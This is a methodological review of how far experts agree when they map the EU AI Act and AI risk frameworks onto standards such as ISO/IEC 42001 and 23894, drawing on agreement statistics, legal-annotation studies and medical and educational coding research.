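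For the yes-or-no question of whether a link exists, as in the 200-pair example, alpha and the overlap figure are best reported together, along with the number of links each mapper recorded. If one mapper records 40 links and the other records only 10, all among those 40, they probably read the documents alike but set different thresholds, which a clearer rule might fix. If each mapper records 25 links and they share 10, the overlap is the same, but different thresholds can't explain their disagreement.

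Agreement on the relationship type can only be measured where both mappers recorded a link, which in the example is 10 pairs. If the mappers chose the same type for six of them, they could report 60% agreement on type, but only six of the 30 links in the two tables match in both existence and type. Some disagreements about type are worse than others. Mappers who enter "subset" and "superset" disagree about which document is more demanding, whereas "equal" and "subset" are at least compatible in one direction. Alpha lets researchers weight these disagreements differently. Artstein and Poesio warn that different weights produce different alphas from the same answers, which makes the result hard to interpret, so researchers should choose the weights before they see the data.

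Strength scores, like the optional ones in NIST's catalogue, have a natural order, and ignoring that order makes agreement look worse than it is. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five people rated how newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances, from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 when the four ratings were treated as unrelated categories and 0.76 when they were treated as an ordered scale, because most of the disagreements were only one step apart.

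### Weights and small samples

A recent AI governance study shows how much the choice of weights can matter. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use, such as limiting how many requests a customer can make. Rating readiness is similar to scoring a link's strength, but not the same. The scale had four points, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A second rater, an engineer from outside the field, scored a random sample of seven mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

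Kappa for these seven pairs of scores is 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. The ratings are the same in each case, but the weights change how much each disagreement counts. Without weights, a one-step difference counts as much as any other. With quadratic weights, it counts one ninth as much as the largest possible difference. Two one-step differences then look mild compared with random pairing, which would have produced some larger gaps. Ansari rightly chose quadratic weights before comparing any ratings and reports all three values in an appendix, but the abstract gives only 0.74, the highest.

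The sample also has only seven mechanisms, and the raters agreed on five. If they had agreed on one more, the weighted kappa would have been 0.87. Even the raw agreement rate is uncertain, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 29% to 96%. Ansari acknowledges the problem and recommends the raw count as the more transparent summary.

To keep the ratings independent, Ansari sealed the original scores before receiving the second rater's. The second rater worked from a brief that contained the scale, the rules and a description of each mechanism, but not the scores or the paper. However, those descriptions came from the study, with evidence about vendors and academic work already selected. The check therefore tests whether two people score the same summary alike, but not whether they would have found and read the evidence alike. A crosswalk study would have the same weakness if its second mapper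 received summaries of the clauses instead of the clauses themselves.

A standard formula puts the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.44 at roughly 0.24 to 0.65, but the true uncertainty is probably larger. The formula assumes, as Hayes and Krippendorff require, that the 200 pairs are independent, which pairs in a crosswalk are not. A mapper who misunderstands one duty may get all 20 pairs in its row wrong, so the example contains something closer to 10 separate tests than 200. Researchers could allow for this by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the score on many random resamples of the data, as long as they resample whole duties rather than single pairs.

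### What counts as good agreement?

The best-known scale for interpreting kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They call a kappa below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They say these divisions are "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists reviewed patient records for signs of multiple sclerosis. The neurologists gave the same diagnosis for only 64 of 149 patients in Winnipeg, a kappa of about 0.21, which is fair on this scale.

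Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. According to Artstein and Poesio, researchers took from his 1980 textbook the rule that values above 0.80 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.80 allow tentative conclusions. He proposed the lower limit cautiously and later described even 0.80 as "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio, who call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art", reviewed a decade of attempts to find the right one for their own field and concluded that the matter was still unsettled.

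The same result can therefore sound good or bad depending on the labels used. The invented mappers' kappa of 0.44 is moderate on the Landis and Koch scale but too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's rule. Ansari's three values range from moderate to substantial on the Landis and Koch scale, but only the highest is above 0.67. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. For the newspaper ratings, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated about a 1% chance that the true alpha was below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80, so the data comfortably pass the 0.67 threshold but almost certainly fall short of 0.80.

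No one has derived a cut-off for crosswalks, and a single one would make little sense because more disagreement is acceptable in planning than in a compliance claim. For a compliance claim, an average may also be the wrong measure. Two mappers could reach an alpha of 0.85 by agreeing on dozens of routine links about documentation and training while disagreeing on whether any clause satisfies the duty to test a high-risk system before sale. Anyone relying on the crosswalk needs a list of the disputed links for each duty as well as the score.

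## How far do experts agree when they apply AI law?

No published study appears to have asked independent experts to map the same AI law to the same standard and then compared their tables. Butt and colleagues come closest to planning one. They acknowledge that their own team coded the items behind the transport crosswalk without an independent test of agreement, and they describe such a test as their immediate next step. Two governance practitioners will use the published codebook to label 30 of the 154 items, ten from each document. Butt and colleagues are aiming for a kappa of at least 0.70 and say the crosswalk will need revision if the labels prove unstable.

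Even high agreement would not show whether the links between items are reliable, because the practitioners will label only each item's subject area, type of obligation and place in the transport system. They won't decide which items match or which of two matching items is stricter. The sample is also small, at 30 items. If these were spread evenly over the eight subject areas, a kappa of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

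Other researchers have collected two sets of judgments without comparing them statistically. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) had two annotators separately assess 12 tools that tell companies how the Act applies to them. The annotators then discussed their differences and published the consensus. Tao and colleagues didn't calculate an agreement score because there were few annotations. They mention one dispute, over whether a tool that explains its reasoning counts as transparent about its checking logic, but don't say how many others there were.

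The evidence therefore comes from related tasks, such as sorting legal duties into categories or judging whether a system complies. Chance-corrected agreement scores were mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 where the experts' answers varied enough for such scores to be informative. The scores come from different statistics, so small differences between them mean little. Nearly all the experts received a finished list of items to judge, which probably raised their agreement.

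### Splitting and sorting duties

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into single duties. They divided the text by paragraph and point, then wherever a new "shall", "must" or "may" began a separate statement. From the resulting 111 candidates they removed 24, including permissions, the Commission's duties, and sentences that only introduce a list. This left 87 requirements from Articles 9 to 15.

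Schnitzer and colleagues extracted 87 requirements, while Butt and colleagues extracted 37 items from a longer stretch of text, Articles 8 to 15 and Annex IV. The two teams had different purposes, so this isn't a reliability test, but it is direct evidence about extracting requirements, a step in making a crosswalk. One unaddressed item lowers a coverage figure by 2.7 percentage points on the list of 37 and by 1.1 on the list of 87. Schnitzer and colleagues say that anyone who applies their rules to the same text will get the same requirements, but they don't report a second team trying it. A second team would still have to judge whether a sentence imposes a duty or merely introduces the duties that follow.

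Four raters then sorted the 87 requirements into those that address risks specific to AI, those that require a process and those that require a document. Agreement was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. It was highest for documentation (0.73) and lowest for AI-specific risk (0.61), where the two raters who agreed least reached 0.46.

This task closely resembles the labelling step of a crosswalk, but the conditions favoured agreement. All four raters worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution. The final set of 87 requirements included 21 on which they had practised, discussing their answers and revising the codebook until agreement passed 0.61. Schnitzer and colleagues caution that agreement within such a group doesn't show that the labels are correct. Three broad categories are also easier to tell apart than Butt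 and colleagues' eight subject areas, yet the result still falls just short of their 0.70 target.

Agreement looks weaker between teams. Schnitzer and colleagues' raters put seven of the eight requirements in Article 12, on logging, under process, because the article mainly requires a capability to record events. Butt and colleagues put the article under incident response, and Dhiman put it under documentation. The three teams therefore used three different labels, though each may have been consistent internally.

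### Judging whether two texts are related

The task closest to recording a crosswalk link appears in *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), which presents a tool that checks descriptions of AI systems against several laws. To test the tool, the researchers hired three licensed attorneys with six to ten years of practice. The attorneys compared 18 articles from the AI Act and California's consumer privacy law with 18 sections of documentation from three AI systems. They gave each of the 324 pairs two scores from 0 to 5, one for how relevant the section was to assessing the article and one for how seriously the section departed from the article's requirements.

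Yang and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pairs rather than differences between the raters. It was 0.64 for relevance and 0.59 for violation. Their description of the analysis doesn't specify whether these figures describe one attorney's scores or the average of all three. An average is more reliable than one attorney's scores, so if 0.64 describes the average, the figure for a single attorney would be only about 0.37. The single-attorney figure is more useful to anyone relying on a crosswalk by one mapper.

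The relevance score resembles a link under the loose rule, and the attorneys scored every pair in the grid, as a careful mapper would. Their task was probably easier than a mapper's because one side of the grid described particular systems, with sections on matters such as the dataset or human oversight, whereas a mapper has to interpret general requirements on both sides. But they took only 8.7 hours on average, or just over a minute and a half per pair, to give two scores and a written reason whenever a score was above zero, and that pace probably made the task harder. It is difficult to say which effect was larger.

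### Judging whether a system complies

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) used expert judgments as the standard for testing language models. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, covering eight uses such as exam proctoring, hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt concerned one article of the Act (9, 10, 12, 14 or 15). They prompted the model to make a third of the excerpts compliant and the rest non-compliant in some way.

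Six people with legal training (students, graduates and qualified lawyers) attended a training session on the Act. Three of them then scored each excerpt for the probability that the system complied with the article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.651. Marino and colleagues call this moderate but too low for strong conclusions, and think it probably reflects the subjectivity of legal judgment.

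Two annotators account for much of the disagreement. One tended to score low, with a bias of −0.917 points, and the other high, with a bias of +0.600. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786, which closes nearly 40% of the gap between the original score and perfect agreement. Marino and colleagues rightly kept both in the dataset to avoid excluding people after seeing their answers, since a low scorer may be the one who reads the Act correctly.

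Agreement also varied by article and was lowest on average for Article 10, on data governance, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where the three scores for each excerpt had mean standard deviations of 0.638 and 0.612. The largest disagreement was over a credit-scoring system judged against Article 9. One annotator gave it 1 and the other two gave it 5. Marino and colleagues compare language models with the median expert score, which in this case is 5, meaning very probably compliant. The median does not reflect the one low score.

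These annotators applied a law to the facts of one system, whereas a mapper compares two sets of requirements and, under the strict rule, has no such facts to use. The annotators' excerpts were short and written around a single article, often with a deliberate fault, which should make agreement easier. A five-point probability scale makes agreement harder, because two annotators can agree that a system probably fails and still choose different numbers.

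Scores were no better in an earlier study that used yes-or-no questions. Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, turned the documentation requirements in a draft of the Act into 65 questions, such as whether the documentation states the system's intended purpose. Three legal experts answered them for two systems, one that predicts medical spending and one that approves credit. Expert 1 was a senior lecturer with a doctorate in law, Expert 2 a doctoral student in law and Expert 3 a master's graduate.

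| Pair of experts | Medical spending: agreement | Medical spending: kappa | Credit approval: agreement | Credit approval: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 83% | 0.46 | 83% | 0.32 |
| 1 and 3 | 82% | 0.39 | 88% | 0.28 |
| 2 and 3 | 71% | 0.15 | 86% | 0.25 |

Experts 1 and 3 agreed more often on the credit system than on the medical one, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower. The majority answered yes to about 94% of the questions on credit approval, compared with 82% on medical spending, so chance alone would produce more matches on credit. Sovrano and colleagues had already used a checking tool to find gaps in the documentation and had filled many of them, which left few reasons to answer no.

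The low kappas therefore exaggerate how often the experts differed, but the differences were still substantial. For the medical spending system, Experts 2 and 3 gave opposite answers to 19 of the 65 questions. The published percentages imply that Expert 1 disagreed with both other experts on only two of the 65, compared with nine for Expert 2 and ten for Expert 3. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that experience with the Act explains the pattern. They also note that Experts 1 and 2 had worked together on an AI Act competition, so some of their agreement may reflect a shared approach.

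Answering a fixed list of questions about whether information is present should be easier than deciding whether two provisions correspond. But the experts had to search about 20 pages of documentation for each system, and the time they spent varied widely. Expert 2 spent 30 minutes on the medical system, while Expert 3 spent about two hours.

### Reviewing links and requirements that a tool proposed

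In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested TERE4AI, a tool that reads a system's documentation and rewrites the EU AI Act's requirements to suit that system. They ran it in November 2026 on a résumé-ranking tool and a program that outlines structures in medical scans. It produced 250 requirements, and five AI ethics experts, none of them lawyers, rated a random sample of 37. The experts saw the text of the Act that each requirement cited. They scored each requirement from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and clarity, and answered yes or no on whether it was specific to the system.

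| Judgment | Pairs of experts on the same side | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 91% | −0.13 |
| Completeness | 93% | −0.12 |
| Clarity | 93% | 0.16 |
| Specific to the system | 92% | 0.15 |

For each of the three scores, two experts were on the same side if both gave at least 4 or both gave less than 4. Of the 184 correctness scores, 175 were a 4 or 5, so randomly paired scores would be on the same side about 91% of the time, and the experts' actual rate was about the same. Alpha counts consistent differences between experts as disagreement, and it fell below zero because one expert gave every requirement a 5 for correctness while two others mostly gave 4s.

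All five experts rated the tool's output highly. They found hardly any faults, so their ratings don't show whether they could have agreed on which requirements were faulty. A better test would include some requirements with known errors.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also collected ratings from a sixth expert, who returned only part of the workbook. That expert scored clarity below 4 for 9 of 17 requirements, while each of the other five did so for at most one of the same 17. The researchers excluded these answers from the main results under a rule they set after the workbooks came back. Including them would not change any majority verdict and would move alpha by at most 0.03. But someone who consulted only the sixth expert would have formed a much worse opinion of the tool's writing.

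One part of the study nearly tests a crosswalk. TERE4AI links duties in the Act to seven voluntary requirements for trustworthy AI, published by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and each rewritten requirement inherits these links. The experts judged whether each rewritten requirement at least partly supported all the voluntary requirements shown beside it, and they said yes in 167 of 178 judgments. Pairs of experts agreed 90% of the time, but yes was so common that chance alone would produce 88% agreement, and alpha was 0.18.

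The experts' task was easier than making links themselves, since they reviewed links the tool had proposed and could not add any it had missed. Their objections are still informative. The tool had linked requirements under Article 11, on technical documentation, to human oversight. One objection was that "creating a technical dossier alone does not operationally enable or assign human oversight". A mapper using the loose rule could still keep the link, because documentation helps the people who oversee a system, but a mapper using the strict rule would have to reject it.

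### Bias, instructions and the law itself

These scores combine several causes of disagreement, which call for different responses. A rater's general strictness is the easiest to detect because it pushes many answers in the same direction. The two annotators in AIReg-Bench show this clearly, as do the ethics experts who favoured 4s or 5s. In a crosswalk, one mapper might record more links than a colleague for nearly every duty. Researchers can estimate how much this matters by adjusting for each rater's average and recalculating the score, but that doesn't show which rater had the right threshold.

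Unclear instructions usually cause trouble with a particular kind of item. In the TERE4AI study, the opposing correctness scores concerned provisions that are optional or apply only under certain conditions. One expert gave two such requirements a 2, objecting that "must" created "an obligation not stated". Another gave both a 5 and said one was correctly framed as optional. A rule on how to treat optional provisions might have settled this disagreement. Article 9(7), which permits testing in real-world conditions, would cause the same problem in a crosswalk.

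Sovrano and colleagues chose not to add rules of this kind. When they disagreed about how to word the questions, they kept close to the Act's text because they considered legal interpretation open and dependent on context. One question is whether the documentation provides installation instructions "where applicable". An expert who thinks a system needs no installation could reasonably answer yes, because nothing is missing, or no, because there are no instructions. Two experts who read the law the same way could therefore be counted as disagreeing.

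Better instructions and practice may improve agreement, but the evidence is weak. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI-generated content under EU law, three coders classified an initial 50 posts with an alpha of 0.55 for the main label. Two coders then classified another 453 posts and reached 0.68. Practice could explain the increase, but so could the drop from three coders to two. Schnitzer and colleagues revised their codebook over several rounds but report only the final agreement, so their study doesn't show how much the revisions improved it.

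Missing facts also cause disagreement. Sovrano and colleagues used software to measure how well the documentation explained each relevant point, and found that their experts disagreed more often where the explanation was poor. The relationship was statistically significant for the credit approval system and for both systems combined, but not for the medical spending system alone. Mappers who work from clause titles or summaries face a similar problem.

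If experts still disagree when they have a clear rule and full information, and after adjusting for how strict each one is, the disagreement probably comes from the law itself. Article 10 requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness but, as Schnitzer and colleagues observe, leaves those terms largely unspecified. Such wording could explain why Marino and colleagues' annotators disagreed most on these two articles. Their results don't prove this, because different annotators scored different excerpts, and a strict or lenient annotator may have affected some articles more than others.

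The medical scan program in the TERE4AI study shows how hard it can be to tell whether experts disagree about the law or the facts. The tool classified the program as high-risk because it treated predicting body statistics from scans as biometric categorisation. Three of the five experts also read the program as high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it and one couldn't tell. Two experts commented that the documentation alone didn't support the rule behind the tool's classification. More facts about the program might have settled the question, or the experts might still have disagreed about what counts as biometric categorisation.

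The credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The low score may have come from a habitually strict annotator, from uncertainty about how to treat something the excerpt left out, or from a different reading of Article 9. Marino and colleagues collected a written justification for every score, so other lawyers could examine these three explanations.

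## How far do experts agree on similar mapping work in other fields?

Researchers in medicine, education and software engineering have measured disagreement between mappers for longer than those in AI governance. None of their studies concerns AI law, but in one medical study, two people independently matched one published document to another, item by item. That is close to the test that nobody has yet run on an AI crosswalk.

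### Matching one medical vocabulary to another

In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (2007), Vikström, Skånér and colleagues matched 972 categories from ICD-10, an international classification of diseases, to SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary with more than 300,000 concepts. Two coders, a primary care physician and a health informatician, each chose the one concept that best fitted a category or recorded that there was none. With so many concepts available, they would almost never have chosen the same one by chance, so percent agreement is more informative here than in a grid where most pairs are obviously unrelated.

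The coders worked through the categories in three random batches and wrote new rules together after the first and second. They agreed on 69% of the first batch and 83% of the last. Overall agreement was 77%, which implies about 79% for the middle batch. One rule was to avoid a group of SNOMED CT concepts with limited clinical value. Many of these had exactly the same wording as the ICD-10 categories, so a coder who matched by title would have chosen them.

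Vikström and colleagues credit the new rules for the improvement. The last batch contained fewer categories that bundle several ICD-10 entries, which were harder to agree on, but that explains only about one percentage point of the 14-point improvement. Practice and discussion could explain more. The coders wrote the rules themselves, so by the last batch they probably shared an understanding that went beyond the written text. A new pair of coders working only from the finished rules might have agreed less.

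Agreement depended heavily on how precise a category was. In the chapter on factors that influence health and contact with health services, the coders agreed on only 23% of categories. One of these, "Person consulting for explanation of investigation findings", could correspond to SNOMED CT concepts for persons, patients or contacts with health care. Agreement was 68% for bundled categories and 82% for the rest. SNOMED CT also has near-duplicates, such as separate concepts for congenital anomalies of the digestive system, the digestive tract and the digestive organs. Other disagreements were slips, such as overlooking the word "acute".

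The coders also rated each match as partial or complete, a simple version of a relationship type. They gave the same rating 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.49 because both rated at least 85% of their matches as complete.

A smaller vocabulary doesn't guarantee higher agreement. In *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System*, two coders matched 187 standardised nursing concepts to a draft classification with about 7,000 entries. They made the same choice for 88 (47%) and reached full agreement only after discussing their differences. The paper suggests that the number of entries may have contributed to the disagreement, along with the coders' different levels of experience and different understandings of terms such as "counseling", "advising" and "emotional support". But Vikström's coders had over 40 times as many concepts to choose from and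 agreed far more often, so size can't be the main explanation.

### Coding clinical questions and notes

Professional coders can disagree even more. In *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) asked three commercial coding firms to express in SNOMED CT the core concepts of 319 question-and-answer pairs from rare-disease research forms. They found no significant agreement among the firms, even when they defined agreement very loosely.

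The firms had more freedom than Vikström's coders. They had to decide what each question's core concept was and could combine several SNOMED CT concepts to express it. They also worked separately, whereas Vikström's coders met between batches to agree on rules. A company that buys a crosswalk from one consultancy is in much the same position as a customer of one of these firms.

Coders also disagree when the target vocabulary has no good match. Hwang, Yu and colleagues (2006) compared how three physicians coded eye-care concepts in five vocabularies. All three physicians agreed on 44% of the concepts in SNOMED CT but only 12% in LOINC, a vocabulary designed mainly for laboratory tests and clinical measurements. Among concepts that a vocabulary covered adequately, agreement ranged from 33% to 64%, and the differences between vocabularies were no longer statistically significant. Some of the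 increase may have come from dropping concepts that were hard to code in any vocabulary. Still, crosswalks have similar gaps. For CE marking, for example, one mapper might leave the row blank while another picks the nearest clause.

Newer studies have found similar problems. In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, two annotators agreed completely on only 21.6% of the pieces of clinical text they coded. The project recruited physicians and final-year medical students and did not require experience with any of the vocabularies. In *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* (Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas, 2018), six medical experts coded 602 items from clinical trials, and a tool that suggested codes increased their agreement. However, coders who accept the same suggestion are not judging independently.

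One recent protocol, *Mapping the terminology of the early rescue chain*, specifies that the researchers will re-examine their rules and give the coders more training if alpha is below 0.67. Marino and colleagues' legal annotators had an alpha of 0.651, just below that threshold.

### Reading rules and privacy policies

The lowest scores come from a study of how people read a regulation. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) gave 17 graduate students in a privacy course 23 paragraphs of a US rule on electronic health records. After a tutorial on six types of ambiguity, such as vague terms and unclear references, the students had 50 minutes to mark every ambiguity they found. They also judged whether software engineers should be able to build software that complies with each paragraph.

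The students found 33 ambiguities each on average, but often not the same ones. Their intraclass correlation for the types of ambiguity was 0.316. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04 on whether a paragraph was free of ambiguity and 0.005, practically chance, on whether engineers could comply with it. About 28% of the answers that Massey and colleagues counted in a related analysis were "no", so random answers in those proportions would have matched about 60% of the time. That left plenty of room for agreement beyond chance, so this score, unlike some of the low scores for AI law, was not low because nearly everyone gave the same answer.

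The students' backgrounds may have affected what they noticed. Those more interested in policy or business found 4.4 times as many words with several meanings as those more interested in technology. The technology group found 1.8 times as many places where the text gave too little detail. Massey and colleagues suggest that professional training may explain this. But the groups had only eight and nine members, and their counts varied so widely that a few students could account for much of the difference.

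Massey and colleagues argue that there is no correct answer to whether a statement is ambiguous, since no expert can prove that it is clear to someone who finds it confusing. But when someone decides whether a software requirement meets a legal obligation, they argue, rules of interpretation can separate correct readings from incorrect ones. That decision is closer to recording a link under the strict rule, and they report that graduate students in earlier research could not make it reliably. Individuals tended to accept requirements that needed more work, while groups tended to reject requirements that already met the law. If mappers behave the same way, replacing one mapper with a committee would remove some false links but also some correct ones.

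Those participants were students, but specialists also disagree about legal language. Bradley's *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy* examined how court-appointed experts interpreted companies' privacy policies and found their methods unreliable and inconsistent. The experts disagreed about what common provisions mean in common situations, such as when a company tries to sell data as part of a reorganisation or liquidation.

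In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues studied the gap between what privacy policies mean and what users understand, and concluded that some policies could be legally deceptive. This is more relevant to people who read a crosswalk than to those who make one, since readers can take an unexplained link to mean more than the mapper intended.

### Matching test questions to school standards

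In education, the overall result of a mapping can depend on who took part. Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2005), in *Measurement Issues in the Alignment of Standards and Assessments*, asked 20 university faculty members and high school teachers to match questions in a California mathematics exam to the skills that the University of California expects of new students. How well the exam appeared to match those expectations varied with the type of rater, the subset of raters whose answers the researchers used, and the method of determining agreement.

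An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Alignment and College Admissions* (Herman, Webb and Zuniga, 2003), was more reassuring about the same exam. It also used 20 faculty members and teachers, and it reported moderate to strong agreement between the two groups on topics and good alignment overall. The two findings are compatible because faculty and teachers can give similar answers as groups while individuals within each group differ widely. The variation between subsets means that a smaller panel drawn from the same 20 people could have reached a different result, though it doesn't establish how many raters would have been enough.

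Disagreement among experts can also change which standards a test appears to cover. Webb, Herman and Webb (2006), in *Alignment of Mathematics State-level Standards and Assessments*, found substantial disagreement about which objectives the test questions matched. Accounting for this disagreement made the test and the standards look less aligned and changed the profile of covered objectives. They attributed the disagreement to unclear standards and too little training.

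Russell and Moncaleano (2020) later tested whether discussion helps, in *Examining the Impact of a Consensus Approach to Content Alignment Studies*. Panels of seven to nine teachers matched the questions in 12 Massachusetts tests to standards, with 30 to 50 standards per test. The teachers first worked alone. When fewer than 70% of a panel gave a question the same rating, the panel discussed it and members could change their ratings. Agreement rose noticeably on every test, but the overall verdicts on alignment barely changed for 11 of the 12.

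The method behind those verdicts helps explain why. For example, a test covers an adequate range of standards in a subject area if it addresses at least half of them, so moving a question from one standard to another will often leave that verdict unchanged. Similarly, a crosswalk's coverage figure can stay the same even when individual links change.

Practice alone did not reliably improve agreement. Each panel worked on three tests in a row, and in most cases its initial agreement did not rise from one test to the next. This slightly strengthens the case that written rules contributed to the improvement among Vikström's coders, although each new test also brought new questions and standards.

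### What carries over to AI crosswalks

The table compares three of these tasks with the task of matching the AI Act to ISO/IEC 42001. The count of 55 items for the standard comes from Butt and colleagues.

| Task | Possible targets | Source text | Correct answer | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease categories to SNOMED CT (Vikström and colleagues) | Over 300,000 concepts | Short categories, some vague or bundled | No accepted reference for matching | Two half-day seminars, then shared rules |
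| Ambiguities in a health-records rule (Massey and colleagues) | Six types, "other" or none | Regulation with undefined terms | None, according to the researchers | Tutorial and short recap |
| Test questions to school standards (Russell and Moncaleano) | 30 to 50 standards | Single test questions | The standard that the question's writer intended | Group training and practice items |
| AI Act duties to ISO/IEC 42001 | 55 items | Legal duties, some with open terms | A court or regulator could settle some links | Decided by each team |

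The low percentages for clinical text are a poor guide to agreement on AI crosswalks, because a mapper with 55 items to choose from can read all of them. But near-duplicates will make mapping harder even in a short list. ISO/IEC 42001 covers risk assessment in clauses 6.1 and 8.2 and has a separate impact assessment. Vikström's coders had to choose one concept, but a crosswalk mapper can list all three provisions, so mappers who are unsure which fits best may differ in how many links they record.

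Imprecise source text will probably reduce agreement in AI crosswalks too, as it did with the vague and bundled disease categories. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, two rheumatologists also performed worse when a diagnosis contained several findings. Mappers are therefore likely to agree more about a specific duty, such as keeping automatic logs, than about "appropriate" accuracy or a paragraph that combines several duties. This fits the results for AI law, where Marino and colleagues' annotators disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15.

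Medical coders can disagree without either being wrong. Vikström and colleagues considered some of the coders' differing SNOMED CT choices good matches for the same category. The same can happen in crosswalks under the loose rule, where two clauses may both help a company meet a duty, but it usually doesn't under the strict rule.

In education, experts' matches between test questions and standards can be checked against the standard each question's writer had in mind. Crosswalks between AI regulations and technical standards usually lack this check. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, came out before the AI Act became law, so its drafters could not have written each clause to satisfy a final article. The draft European risk-management standard does have an annex relating it to the Act's requirements. Mappers could compare their links with that annex, though the standard's drafters could also be wrong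 about whether a clause is sufficient.

Training is the hardest factor to compare. Vikström's coders had shared rules and agreed far more than the three professional firms. This suggests that rules matter more than credentials, although the firms also had a looser task. Massey's near-zero scores probably don't apply to experienced lawyers, because the participants were students with a short tutorial and about two minutes per paragraph. The three attorneys in Yang and colleagues' study had even less time per pair of texts but still reached 0.64 for relevance.

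## Where do published crosswalks contradict each other?

Published crosswalks often differ, but two contradict each other only if their mappers asked the same question about the same pair of provisions and gave opposite answers. They may also differ because one mapper used an earlier draft, ignored a family of standards or recorded weaker links. The comparisons below show how much a company's conclusions can depend on which crosswalk it uses. They can't measure reliability, because the mappers didn't work independently from a shared codebook.

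### One crosswalk and its revision

NIST's website hosts two versions of a crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894, a standard that gives guidance on managing AI risk. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) came out on the same day as the framework. It was a draft for comment and used the final draft of the standard. NIST now lists that version as superseded and links to a revised one from the US standards committee INCITS/AI, dated 14 August 2025. Both versions link the standard's clauses only to the framework's four functions, not to its 72 subcategories.

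The revision adds five links:

| AI RMF function | Clause of ISO/IEC 23894 added in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Govern | 5.6 Evaluation |
| Govern | 6.1 General |
| Map | 6.4.2.2 Identification of assets and their value |
| Measure | 6.4.4 Risk evaluation |
| Manage | 5.6 Evaluation |

It also lists some sub-clauses that the 2023 version covered with a heading. If each of those headings is replaced with its sub-clauses, the two versions share 33 of 38 distinct links, or 87%. This overlap is high, but the second team was revising the first team's table, not working independently.

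The revised table on NIST's site doesn't include a reason for the additions. Changes to the standard probably don't explain most of them. The 2023 table includes clauses 5.5 and 5.7, so the draft must have had a clause 5.6, and by the same logic it had a 6.1 and a 6.4.2.2. The first mappers could have linked those clauses but didn't. The most surprising omission was clause 6.4.4, on risk evaluation, which was missing from the table for two and a half years even though the Measure function is about assessing, analysing and tracking risks.

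Whether the revision removed any links depends on how you read the 2023 table. Under Map, the table listed the heading 6.4.2, "Risk identification", followed by three of its sub-clauses. If the heading covered only those three, the revision removed no links. If it covered all of 6.4.2, the revision removed the link between Map and clause 6.4.2.5, on identifying controls, and the link to 6.4.2.2 wasn't new. The 2025 version avoids this ambiguity by marking each heading "all sub-clauses" or "specific sub-clauses".

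The 2025 version also has a note that clause 6.2, "Communication and consultation", does not map to the AI RMF. The blank is therefore deliberate, but the note gives no reason for it, and the table links Govern to clause 5.4.5, "Establishing communication and consultation". Both entries could be right, since setting up a consultation process is different from consulting people. Another mapper could still reasonably link clause 6.2 to Govern 4.3, which includes sharing information.

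The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a table from a vendor of compliance software, disagrees with the NIST-hosted table about the clause titled "Scope, Context and Criteria". The vendor links it to two AI RMF items, under Govern and Measure, while the NIST-hosted table links it to Map and Measure. The vendor also numbers the clause 6.2, while the NIST-hosted table numbers it 6.3. This is probably a numbering error, and it would explain why the vendor's table seems to contradict the note.

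Even tables from one provider can be hard to reconcile. NIST (2025) also hosts a crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, which INCITS/AI supplied on the same day as the revision. It links two clauses, "Recording and reporting" and "Monitoring and review", to Govern 1, on the organisation's policies and practices for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 23894 has clauses with the same titles, but its crosswalk links them only to functions other than Govern. The clauses may differ in content, since one standard is about impact assessments and the other about risk management as a whole. Still, Govern 1 seems to fit the ISO/IEC 23894 clauses at least as well.

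Crosswalks also map risk treatment differently. Microsoft's crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001, also on NIST's site, links that standard's risk treatment clauses to Govern 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, among others. The ISO/IEC 23894 crosswalk puts risk treatment only under Manage. A company that combined these tables into one compliance plan would file similar work under different functions.

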